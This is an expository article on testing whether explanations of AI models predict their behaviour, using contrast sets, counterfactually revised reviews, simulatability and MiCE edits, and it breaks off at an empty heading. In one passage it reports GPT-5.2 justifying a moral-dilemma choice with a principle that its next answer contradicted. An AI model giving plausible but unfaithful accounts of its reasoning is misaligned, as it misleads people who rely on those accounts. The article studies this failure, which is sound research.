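# Using contrast sets to test whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour

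## What it means for an explanation to predict a model's behaviour

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does. An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, so researchers need a way to check it. One way is to give the explanation to an observer (a person or another model) and ask the observer to predict what the explained model will do on an input the observer has not seen it handle. An explanation that captures how the model works should make these predictions more accurate. The new inputs can come from a contrast set, which is a group of small, deliberate edits of one existing example. Researchers first developed contrast sets to test the models themselves.

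### A film-review classifier

The running example is a classifier that takes the text of a film review and outputs either positive or negative. Each review has a gold label, which is the answer the task defines as correct. Developers train the model on reviews with their gold labels (the training data), then count how many gold labels it reproduces on reviews they kept out of training (the test data). Both sets usually come from the same source. For example, the IMDb collection has 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing.

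Suppose most reviews of horror films in the source are negative and most reviews of romantic films are positive. A classifier could then label most of these reviews correctly by following either opinion words, such as "dull" and "gripping", or genre words, such as "horror" and "romantic". The invented reviews below show where the two rules give different labels.

| Review | Gold label | Output if the classifier follows opinion words | Output if it follows genre words |
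|---|---|---|---|
| A dull horror film with a tired plot | negative | negative | negative |
| A gripping horror film with a clever plot | positive | positive | negative |
| A dull romantic film with a tired plot | negative | negative | positive |
| A gripping romantic film with a clever plot | positive | positive | positive |

If the source has many reviews like those in the first and last rows and hardly any like those in the middle two, training does little to favour one rule over the other. Testing on reviews from the same source also does little to distinguish the two classifiers.

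The example simplifies a real finding. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained linear classifiers on about 1,700 IMDb reviews. These classifiers add up a weight for each word. The words with high weights included "romantic" on the positive side and "horror" on the negative side, along with unlikely words such as "my", "has" and "minutes".

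### How a spurious cue passes an ordinary test

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) describes the problem in terms of decision boundaries, which it defines as divisions of all possible inputs by label. A boundary can be written as the set of pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The gold labels determine the correct boundary for the task, and the model's outputs determine its own. When the data have systematic gaps, a model with a much simpler boundary than the correct one can still score well, because the test inputs fall outside the regions where the two boundaries differ.

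Such gaps often come from the habits of the people who write the data. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in its entailment pairs, though nothing about cats or sleep rules out entailment. Such a word is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the data but does not make the label apply. In the causal terms Kaushik and colleagues use, changing the cue alone would not change the correct label, just as the first review in the table stays negative when "romantic" replaces "horror".

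A model can score well above chance using such cues alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), researchers trained a small classifier on SNLI with the premise removed. It reached 61.6% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same answer and 89.4% for the same kind of model with both sentences. They conclude that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations. The figures show that the cue is in the data and that a model can use it when it has no other information, but they do not establish the researchers' conclusion, because a model that sees both sentences may not need the cue. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Srikanth and Rudinger in which models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the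 one-sentence shortcuts.

Whether a particular model uses a particular cue therefore has to be tested by experiment. In MNLI, another inference dataset, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this association does not show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They use a language model to edit a cue out of the text while preserving whatever determines the correct label, then measure how far the classifier's probability for the cue's associated label drops. Of ten candidate cues, this procedure confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely used older language models. It confirmed none on sentiment data. That null result covers only the candidates the procedure proposed, but it is a good reason to say only that a film-review classifier may follow genre words.

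The type of model also matters. Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite reviews to reverse their verdicts, changing no more than necessary. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 80% on the originals to 51% on the rewritten reviews, about chance, while BERT's fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Genre words cannot explain all of the linear classifier's drop, because many other irrelevant words also had high weights.

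Larger models can also pick up such cues when the training data are lopsided enough. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews filtered so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 and the rest a score of 0 to 2, then measured the model's reliance on the cue with test reviews that had the opposite pattern. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar experiment on restaurant reviews, in which the model learned to predict positive sentiment when ambiance came up. The researchers planted the cue in these experiments, so they knew in advance what a correct explanation would have to mention, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

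### Explanations as claims about behaviour

Suppose the classifier has labelled the first review in the table negative, and somebody wants to know why. The simplest kind of answer is a highlight, a selection of words from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, describe two properties that researchers look for in a highlight. It is sufficient if the selected words alone would support the same output, and comprehensive if the remaining words would not. In their example, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. Highlighting only "extraordinarily horrendous" is not comprehensive, because the refusal still implies a negative verdict.

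Both properties are predictions about altered inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat heat-maps, which score each word's importance, as claims that researchers can test by erasing words. If the heat-map for the first review highlights "horror", removing that word should change the output. The heat-map does not show what the output would be if "romantic" or "war" replaced it, so an observer has to guess.

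An explanation that names a concept, such as the horror genre, also covers reviews that never contain the word, for instance one that describes a haunted house and a great deal of blood. Some developers build concepts into the model itself. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates concepts that experts have specified and then uses them to produce its output, so a person can change a concept and see the effect on the output. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which experts' corrections significantly improved a model's assessment of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays.

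A language model can also write an explanation as a sentence, which often applies to many inputs besides the one it explains. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation has predicted the model correctly, although it is false about birds. In their real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered "no", so the explanation predicted the model wrongly, although it is true about Morocco.

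Other explanations describe activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce its output. Researchers may report that a particular neuron represents a concept. They may report the same of a feature extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Lee and colleagues use a hypothetical translation model to show why testing such claims also requires new inputs. In the model's training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron is active on all of them and makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron might respond to profession, which would mean the model is biased, or to gender, which would not. No sentence in the training data can show which. Similarly, a neuron that is active on negative horror reviews could respond to the genre or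 the verdict, and a review like the one in the second row of the table would help to show which.

In each of these cases the observer tries to predict the model's output, not the gold label. Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, g(x) the gold label, and h(x) the prediction of an observer who has read the explanation. A test of the model compares f(x) with g(x), and a test of the explanation compares h(x) with f(x). For example, an observer who has learned that the classifier goes by genre will predict "negative" for the gripping horror film. If the classifier returns "negative", the explanation passes the test because the observer predicted the output correctly, even though the classifier made a mistake.

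Jacovi and Goldberg insist on leaving gold labels out because people need explanations of wrong outputs as much as of right ones, and because gold labels bring in human ideas of what the model ought to do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly separates the model's behaviour from human judgement when it scores edits that a model proposes to explain its own answer. One score records whether the edit flips the model's prediction, and another records how much it overlaps with the evidence that human annotators marked.

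### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping the two apart. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct.

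Simulatability depends on the observer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Chen and colleagues apply the term to explanations, meaning how well people can predict a model's outputs with their help. They also give the clearest example of an explanation that is faithful but not simulatable, which is the full list of a model's weights, the numbers set by training. The list is perfectly faithful because anyone who runs the computation with those weights gets the model's output every time, but a person who reads it learns almost nothing about what the model will do with the next review.

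Researchers do not all distinguish faithfulness from prediction in the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that standard, the list of weights would not be a faithful explanation for an observer who cannot use it. It is clearer to keep the two terms separate and treat successful prediction as evidence of faithfulness.

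Plausibility is the weakest guide to whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and gave the reasonable explanation that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied going straight on again.

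The evidence is less clear on how often plausible explanations mislead. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible explanations were and how precise people's predictions from them were. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness based on activation patching, which involves replacing some of a model's activations to see how the output changes. The two results concern different measures and tasks, and the second comes with a warning about its small sample. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the proxies they use rest on different assumptions.

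### Behaviour and internal computation

Prediction tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. They require only inputs and outputs, so researchers can run them on a model whose weights are secret. Other methods, such as activation patching, inspect or alter the model's internal computation and compare it with the explanation.

Lee and colleagues stress that two models can behave identically but rely on radically different mechanisms. For example, one film-review classifier might respond to the word "horror" and another to words such as "blood" and "scream". If these words always appear together in the test reviews, the explanation "it goes by the word horror" will predict both classifiers equally well, but it is faithful to only the first. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same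 reasoning process. They do not defend this assumption, and the two classifiers show how it can fail on any limited set of inputs.

Explanations based on a model's internals are also difficult to test. According to Lee and colleagues, altering an internal feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same alteration can work on one input but not on a similar one, and several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. They want claims about internal mechanisms to yield falsifiable predictions, which again requires trying new inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or group of similar inputs, rather than seeking one that is faithful without exception, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere.

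### Where the prediction test comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) is the usual reference for testing explanations by prediction. They objected that researchers largely relied on recognising a good explanation when they saw one. They also argued that accuracy figures could not replace explanations, because people often cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode.

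They sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the most direct kind, real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a cheaper kind, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. The cheapest kind involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. It makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

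Prediction is one of the simplified tasks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what to change in the input to get a different, desired output. For the first review in the table, someone who believes that the classifier relies on genre would say to replace "horror" with "romantic".

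Later researchers kept the name but changed the task. Chen and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues supply the changed input themselves and ask the observer to predict the model's output. In Mayne and colleagues' example, a model gives different answers about heart disease for two patients whose profiles differ only in age, so an explanation of the first answer that leaves out age will not help an observer predict the second. Chen and colleagues also had a reason to move away from forward simulation on the explained input, because an explanation may already contain the answer the observer is supposed to predict.

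Doshi-Velez and Kim had human observers in mind, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models. Explanations improved the predictions of both, but how much depended on the observer and on how the researchers constructed the changed questions.

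## Contrast sets and counterfactually revised data

To test whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, researchers need inputs that resemble the one it explains but may get a different output. Around 2020, two groups published methods in which people write such inputs by editing existing examples, though neither group tested explanations. Gardner and colleagues edited test data to measure models more strictly. Kaushik and colleagues edited both training and test data, mainly to make models rely less on spurious cues.

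### What a contrast set is

A contrast set starts from a pivot, which is an example x from the test data. Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around x as the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d measures the distance between two inputs, ε is a small number and y′ is the correct label of x′. The set contains every input close to the pivot, each with its correct label. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from it. The writers usually pick inputs whose label differs from the pivot's, but some edits keep the label.

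If the pivot is the review "A dull horror film with a tired plot", its contrast set could include "A gripping horror film with a clever plot", because only a few words differ and the correct label becomes positive. The edit has to be small so that it keeps the pivot's other cues, here the word "horror".

A model passes a contrast set if f(x′) = g(x′) for the pivot and every edited input in the set. Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets that the model passes. A classifier that goes by genre gets one of the two reviews in this pair right, but its consistency on the pair is zero. Larger sets are harder to pass. For example, someone who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin passes, on average, one in four sets of two examples and one in eight sets of three.

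The definition does not include a way to measure d or choose the sample. Gardner and colleagues left both to experts, whom they asked to write something similar to the pivot but different in a way that matters for the task. So ε has no numerical value, and an edit is small if an expert judges it to be small.

### How the experts wrote the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who build a dataset also write its contrast sets, ideally before releasing it. The builders first list the phenomena the dataset should test, then draw pivots from the test data and edit them according to the list. They should not train models on the contrast sets, since a model could learn new shortcuts from them.

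The kinds of edit depend on the task. For DROP, a reading dataset that requires arithmetic and sorting, the editors added reasoning steps to questions, reversed their meaning (for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest") and changed the order of events. For dependency parsing, where a program works out which words in a sentence belong together, they concentrated on prepositions. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks, but if it is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase describes the demanding.

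Crowd workers or automatic rules can produce edits with less effort from researchers, but Gardner and colleagues advise against relying on them. Crowd workers may not understand which phenomena the dataset is about. Automatic rules can produce easy variations, but a program that changes a text so that a different label applies usually has to be able to do the task already.

Gardner and colleagues also decided against writing edits with a model in the loop, which would mean checking each edit against a model and keeping those it gets wrong. Edits selected this way reflect that model's faults, when the aim is to describe the correct boundary. Even seeing the model's outputs while editing can bias the writer. A set written without a model also gives a fairer comparison between models, because none of them influenced it. They do allow testing a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena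 to focus on.

The work took one to three minutes per example for most datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Parsing examples took about 15 minutes each because few sentences allowed the desired change. Three people spent about 70 hours on the film reviews.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. On each, they tested a model that was at or near the best available at the time, so all the scores are now out of date. The third column is calculated from their counts of examples and sets.

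| Dataset | Task | Edits per set (average) | Score on original test data | Score on edits | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | reading with arithmetic | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
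| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | order of events | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref | whom or what a text refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English | attachment of prepositions | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES | applying a described cause to a new case | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

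The scores are percentages, but they measure accuracy for some tasks and overlap with the correct answer for others, and the sets differ in size between tasks. Comparing scores within a row is therefore safer than comparing them between rows.

In NLVR2, one original sentence states that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Each edit makes the sentence false by changing the dogs to cats, changing two to three, making the colours different or replacing a photograph. Across the NLVR2 contrast sets, the model's accuracy on edited examples was 61.1%, but it got every example right in only 30.1% of the sets.

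In about a fifth of the IMDb pairs, the model gave both reviews the same label even though the edit had reversed the verdict. It was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, close to the pair failure rate, so the model was hardly ever wrong on both reviews of a pair. Since there are only two possible labels, nearly all the failures came from giving both reviews the same one.

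The parser had the same problem. Parsers of its type scored 95.7% on a standard collection of parsed sentences, yet its consistency was 17.3% on a choice that usually had only two reasonable answers. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost never changed its decision based on the words after the preposition. It appeared to have a fixed preference for linking "with" to "demanded" or to "talks". Ordinary test data might never reveal this, because any particular combination of three words is rare.

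### Were the edited examples just harder?

The scores might also have fallen because the edited examples were harder or had more mistakes in their labels. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered examples from four datasets themselves. They used at least 100 original examples per dataset and one edited version of each, and nobody answered examples they had written themselves.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edits | Change for people | Change for the model |
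|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

Harder examples can explain very little of the model's drop on IMDb. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so harder questions probably explain part of the model's 15.1-point drop. The check left out DROP and MC-TACO, where the models lost the most.

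DROP provides some indirect evidence that difficulty alone does not explain the lower scores on edited questions. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of its edits by type. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps, which should be the hardest if only difficulty mattered, but 53.2 on questions with reversed meaning and 47.3 on questions with reordered events. Many of the original questions asked about events in the same order as the passage, so a model could have learned to rely on that order.

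### Counterfactual revisions by crowd workers

Training a classifier reinforces its use of any feature that helps to predict the label, so ordinary statistics cannot identify which cues are spurious. Kaushik and colleagues therefore define spurious cues in causal terms. In their account, a spurious association arises from confounding, such as a common cause. For example, if studios with little money made many horror films and also paid little for scripts, horror would be associated with negative reviews.

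The way to tell such an association from a causal one is to intervene, which means changing one factor and leaving the rest alone. No automatic tool could do this reliably with text, so Kaushik and colleagues paid people to do it. They gave crowd workers a document and a new target label, with three instructions:

- the new label must apply to the revised document;
- the document must remain coherent;
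- the worker must make no unnecessary changes.

For the sentiment data, Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and sampled about 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, they accepted neither revision. When both were acceptable, they kept one at random.

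The workers reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. Some replaced "3 stars out of 10" with "8 stars out of 10". Others put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, or changed the description of a world from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

Natural language inference needed more revisions because it has three labels. For each of 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise instead. Three further workers then judged whether each new label was correct. When the three disagreed, Kaushik and colleagues checked the pair themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data. In total, 518 workers contributed to the final datasets, and the project cost $10,778.14.

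### How classifiers did on revised text

Linear classifiers fell to chance on the revised reviews, as the previous section described. A Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions, did little better. After training on about 1,700 original reviews, it scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revisions. The same network also lost accuracy in the other direction. When trained only on revisions, it scored 89.1% on revisions and 62.5% on originals. When trained on both, it scored about 82% on originals and 92% on revisions.

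Another experiment tested whether the unedited parts of the reviews contain cues. Kaushik and colleagues deleted from the training reviews the words that workers had changed, then trained classifiers on what was left. The remaining text contained weak cues, even though it fits a positive verdict as well as a negative one. On complete reviews, the Bi-LSTM reached 60.2% accuracy and a linear classifier 57.8%, while BERT stayed at chance with 49.2%.

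The inference results show larger drops. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training data | Original pairs | Pairs with a revised premise | Pairs with a revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

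Even training on all 500,000 pairs left a 36-point gap between scores on original pairs and scores on pairs with a revised premise. Replacing most of the 8,300 original pairs with revised ones narrowed the gap to 9 points but lowered scores on the original pairs by 4 points.

Pairs with a revised premise are so difficult because the hypothesis stays the same while the correct label changes. Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypotheses. It scored 69.0% on original pairs but 15.4% on pairs with a revised premise, far below chance. Such a classifier must give the same answer to an original pair and to both of its revisions. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions; otherwise, it is right for exactly one of them. Its accuracy on the revisions should therefore be half its error rate on the originals, or 15.5%.

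BERT's 54.3% is far above that level, so BERT was using the premise in many cases. The drop shows that it used the premise less well than its score of 90.4% suggests.

### How the two methods differ

The difference in purpose explains most of the other differences. Gardner and colleagues wanted a strict test, so they relied on experts who knew what each dataset was supposed to measure. Kaushik and colleagues wanted thousands of training examples, too many for a few experts to write, so they used crowd workers. Their revisions help in training because workers had no reason to change a word such as "horror" when they reversed a review's sentiment. The word is therefore about equally common in positive and negative reviews in the combined data, and a classifier gains little by using it.

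The two groups also limited the size of edits differently. Gardner and colleagues had experts choose edits that tested a listed phenomenon, and the label could stay the same. Kaushik and colleagues always required a new label, but workers could make any edit that produced it without unnecessary changes.

More than one edit can satisfy that rule. Kaushik and colleagues compared where two workers had changed the same review. On average, the places both had changed made up 25.5% of the places either had changed. The share was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. An observer who correctly predicts the model's output on one worker's revision might therefore be wrong about the other's.

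Gardner and colleagues based their IMDb edits on reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used, so the experts' edits can be roughly compared with the crowd workers'. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on the experts' edits. The closest result for the crowd workers' edits comes from a BERT model trained on 19,000 original reviews, whose accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.3%. The experts' edits appear to have been harder for BERT, but these figures do not show whether those edits were smaller, subtler or just different.

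### Language models since 2020

Larger models soon did well on the film reviews. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models for specific tasks, and the best classified 95.7% of the edited IMDb reviews correctly. They also ran Flan-T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on nine of Gardner and colleagues' ten contrast sets. Its consistency was much higher than the 2020 figures on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but was high in absolute terms only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, better scores on ordinary examples did not bring better consistency. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset. These gaps remained even though the model's training had included data for all nine tasks.

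Researchers have also built new datasets on the same principle, such as CondaQA, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages that include a negation. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), crowd workers edited each passage in three ways, including removing the negation and changing which part of the sentence it applies to. The third edit is a paraphrase. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) list earlier results for BERT-large, which answered 46.3% of the questions correctly but had a consistency of only 2.2%, meaning the share of groups in which it got every version right. Its consistency was 44.2% for paraphrases and 12.4% for edits that removed the negation. A paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged, so a model can pass by ignoring the edit. The best earlier result they list is a consistency of 33.5%, from a version of RoBERTa with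 extra training on negation. These models are small by current standards.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) provide figures from April 2026 for more recent models. They wrote 350 logic questions from templates, reworded each one four times, and counted a question and its rewordings as consistent only if the model answered all five correctly.

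| Model | Accuracy on the base question | Families with all five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

The scoring rule is the same as for contrast consistency, but most of the rewordings keep the correct answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly in 94.6% of families when the rewording reversed the correct answer. It did worst, at 72.4%, on contrapositives, which keep the correct answer but turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Unlike the 2020 film-review classifier, which failed to change its output when it should have, GPT-5.4-mini mainly erred by changing its answer when it should not have. Allowing it more reasoning raised its consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%.

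Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested more directly whether models fail to react to an edit. They took 50 programming problems and had Claude Sonnet 4 swap a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times in succession. Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these against the tests for the original problem. In 46% of cases the program still passed, meaning it solved the original problem. The rate was 34% when they also hid the function's name, which hinted at the original task.

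The 54% of programs that failed the old tests are harder to interpret. Ismailov and Asanova count them as having adapted, but did not check whether they solved the new problem, and the models already failed about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems. One of the tested models had also written the edits, which Gardner and colleagues' advice was meant to prevent.

### Adversarial examples, minimal pairs and challenge sets

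Contrast sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both use small edits to expose a model's errors. An adversarial example changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same. If replacing "film" with "movie" makes a classifier switch from negative to positive, the new review is an adversarial example. Attackers usually find such edits by trying many on the model they want to fool. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the opposite of their own method, which changes the correct label without considering the model's output.

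Minimal pairs are much older than contrast sets. In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "bat" and "pat". The pair shows that speakers treat the two sounds as distinct. Language researchers have long used pairs of sentences in the same way to test programs. Gardner and colleagues extended pairs to sets and required the model to get the whole set right.

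A challenge set is a collection of examples, sometimes minimal pairs, that test a particular difficulty, such as negation or rare grammar. Researchers often write these examples from scratch, so a model may score low only because they differ from its training data. Contrast sets start from existing test examples, and Gardner and colleagues warn people who write them not to introduce new kinds of difficulty.

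### When the edit is the explanation

All the methods so far use the edit as a test item, but an edit can also serve as the explanation. People often explain an event by saying why it happened instead of something else, which philosophers call a contrastive explanation. One way to explain why a classifier labelled a review negative and not positive is to show a small change to the review that would have made the output positive.

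Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built a program, MiCE, that finds such changes. Given an input x and a target output y_c that differs from f(x), it looks for an edited input e(x) with f(e(x)) = y_c. It works in two stages:

1. Ross and colleagues hide the words that most affect the classifier's output, and train a second language model to fill the gaps in a way that suits a given label.
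2. For a new input, MiCE hides some of the words, asks this second model to fill the gaps to suit the target label, and runs the classifier on the results. It varies the share of hidden words to find a small edit that produces the target output.

On IMDb, MiCE changed the classifier's output for every review, with edits equal to about 17% of the words on average. It succeeded on 91.5% of multiple-choice reading questions, with edits equal to about 33% of the words. It does not guarantee the smallest possible edit, and each IMDb edit took about 15 seconds to find.

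MiCE edits, contrast sets and adversarial examples place different conditions on the correct label and the model's output.

| Edited input | Correct label | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Example in a contrast set | usually changes | plays no part in the writing |
| Adversarial example | stays the same | changes |
| MiCE edit | may change or stay the same | changes to the target |

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in Gardner and colleagues' IMDb contrast set, using 76 reviews for which the human edit also changed the classifier's output. MiCE and people changed similar shares of the words, about 18% and 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People edited what makes a review positive or negative, while MiCE searched for whatever would change this classifier's output, so the low overlap is not a fault in MiCE.

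In one review that MiCE edited, the reviewer praises a film's depth and acting and gives it 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 and little else, which was enough to make the classifier output "negative", although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 edits that each changed no more than 5% of a review. Ratings were among the words that MiCE removed or inserted far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest.

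A language model can also write such an edit for its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the prompt contains the model's classification of a paragraph and an instruction to make minimal changes to the paragraph that would reverse the classification. In the sample exchange, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Unlike MiCE, the model does not test its edit before answering, so the edit is a prediction that may be wrong.

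A successful MiCE edit cannot be wrong in this way, because the program has already run the classifier on it. For the same reason, it gives little evidence about other inputs. The 7/10 review suggests that the classifier gives the rating more weight than the rest of the text, but a single edit could reflect a peculiarity of that review. To find out, an observer would have to predict the classifier's output when the rating changes in reviews that MiCE has not edited.

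## Why edited pairs test an explanation better than random inputs

Gardner and colleagues expected expert-written contrast sets to give a much more accurate measure of how well a model follows its task than a random selection of examples would. A similar argument applies to explanations. The version below is a reconstruction from several papers, most of which deal with other questions.

1. An explanation identifies features of the input that the model's output depends on.
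2. It therefore implies what the model will output if those features change, and if other features change instead.
3. On most ordinary inputs, rival explanations predict the same output, because the features they identify usually occur together.
4. An edit that changes one of these features without the other makes the rival explanations predict different outputs, so the model's actual output counts against at least one of them.

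If all four steps hold, a few dozen well-chosen edits can distinguish between explanations that would score almost the same on an equal number of random inputs.

### From features to predictions

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) test whether a feature caused a model's decision by altering the feature, and they measure its importance by how much the model's behaviour changes. The possible alterations include human edits like those that Kaushik and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues collected. Under this definition of importance, "genre matters" implies that changing the genre can change the output.

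An explanation also implies where the output will stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests of heat-maps in which researchers erase the words with the lowest scores and expect no change. Some methods produce their explanations by optimising predictions. Mayne and colleagues cite LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum of features to the model's outputs on altered versions of an input. The weights are the explanation, and anyone can use them to calculate how the output should change when a word is removed.

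Explanations in ordinary language can be just as specific. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. Asked to explain some code, the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". If these names caused the error, renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent it. The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses to the original code and in 1 of 30 after the renaming.

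Sometimes the prediction is unclear because the explanation doesn't specify the alternative to the output. Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a company that hires one candidate. Her relevant degree may explain why the company hired her instead of nobody, but not instead of a rival with the same degree. With only two labels, as in the film-review example, the alternative is obvious. With more labels, an explanation may imply that the output will change but not what the new output will be.

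### Where rival explanations disagree

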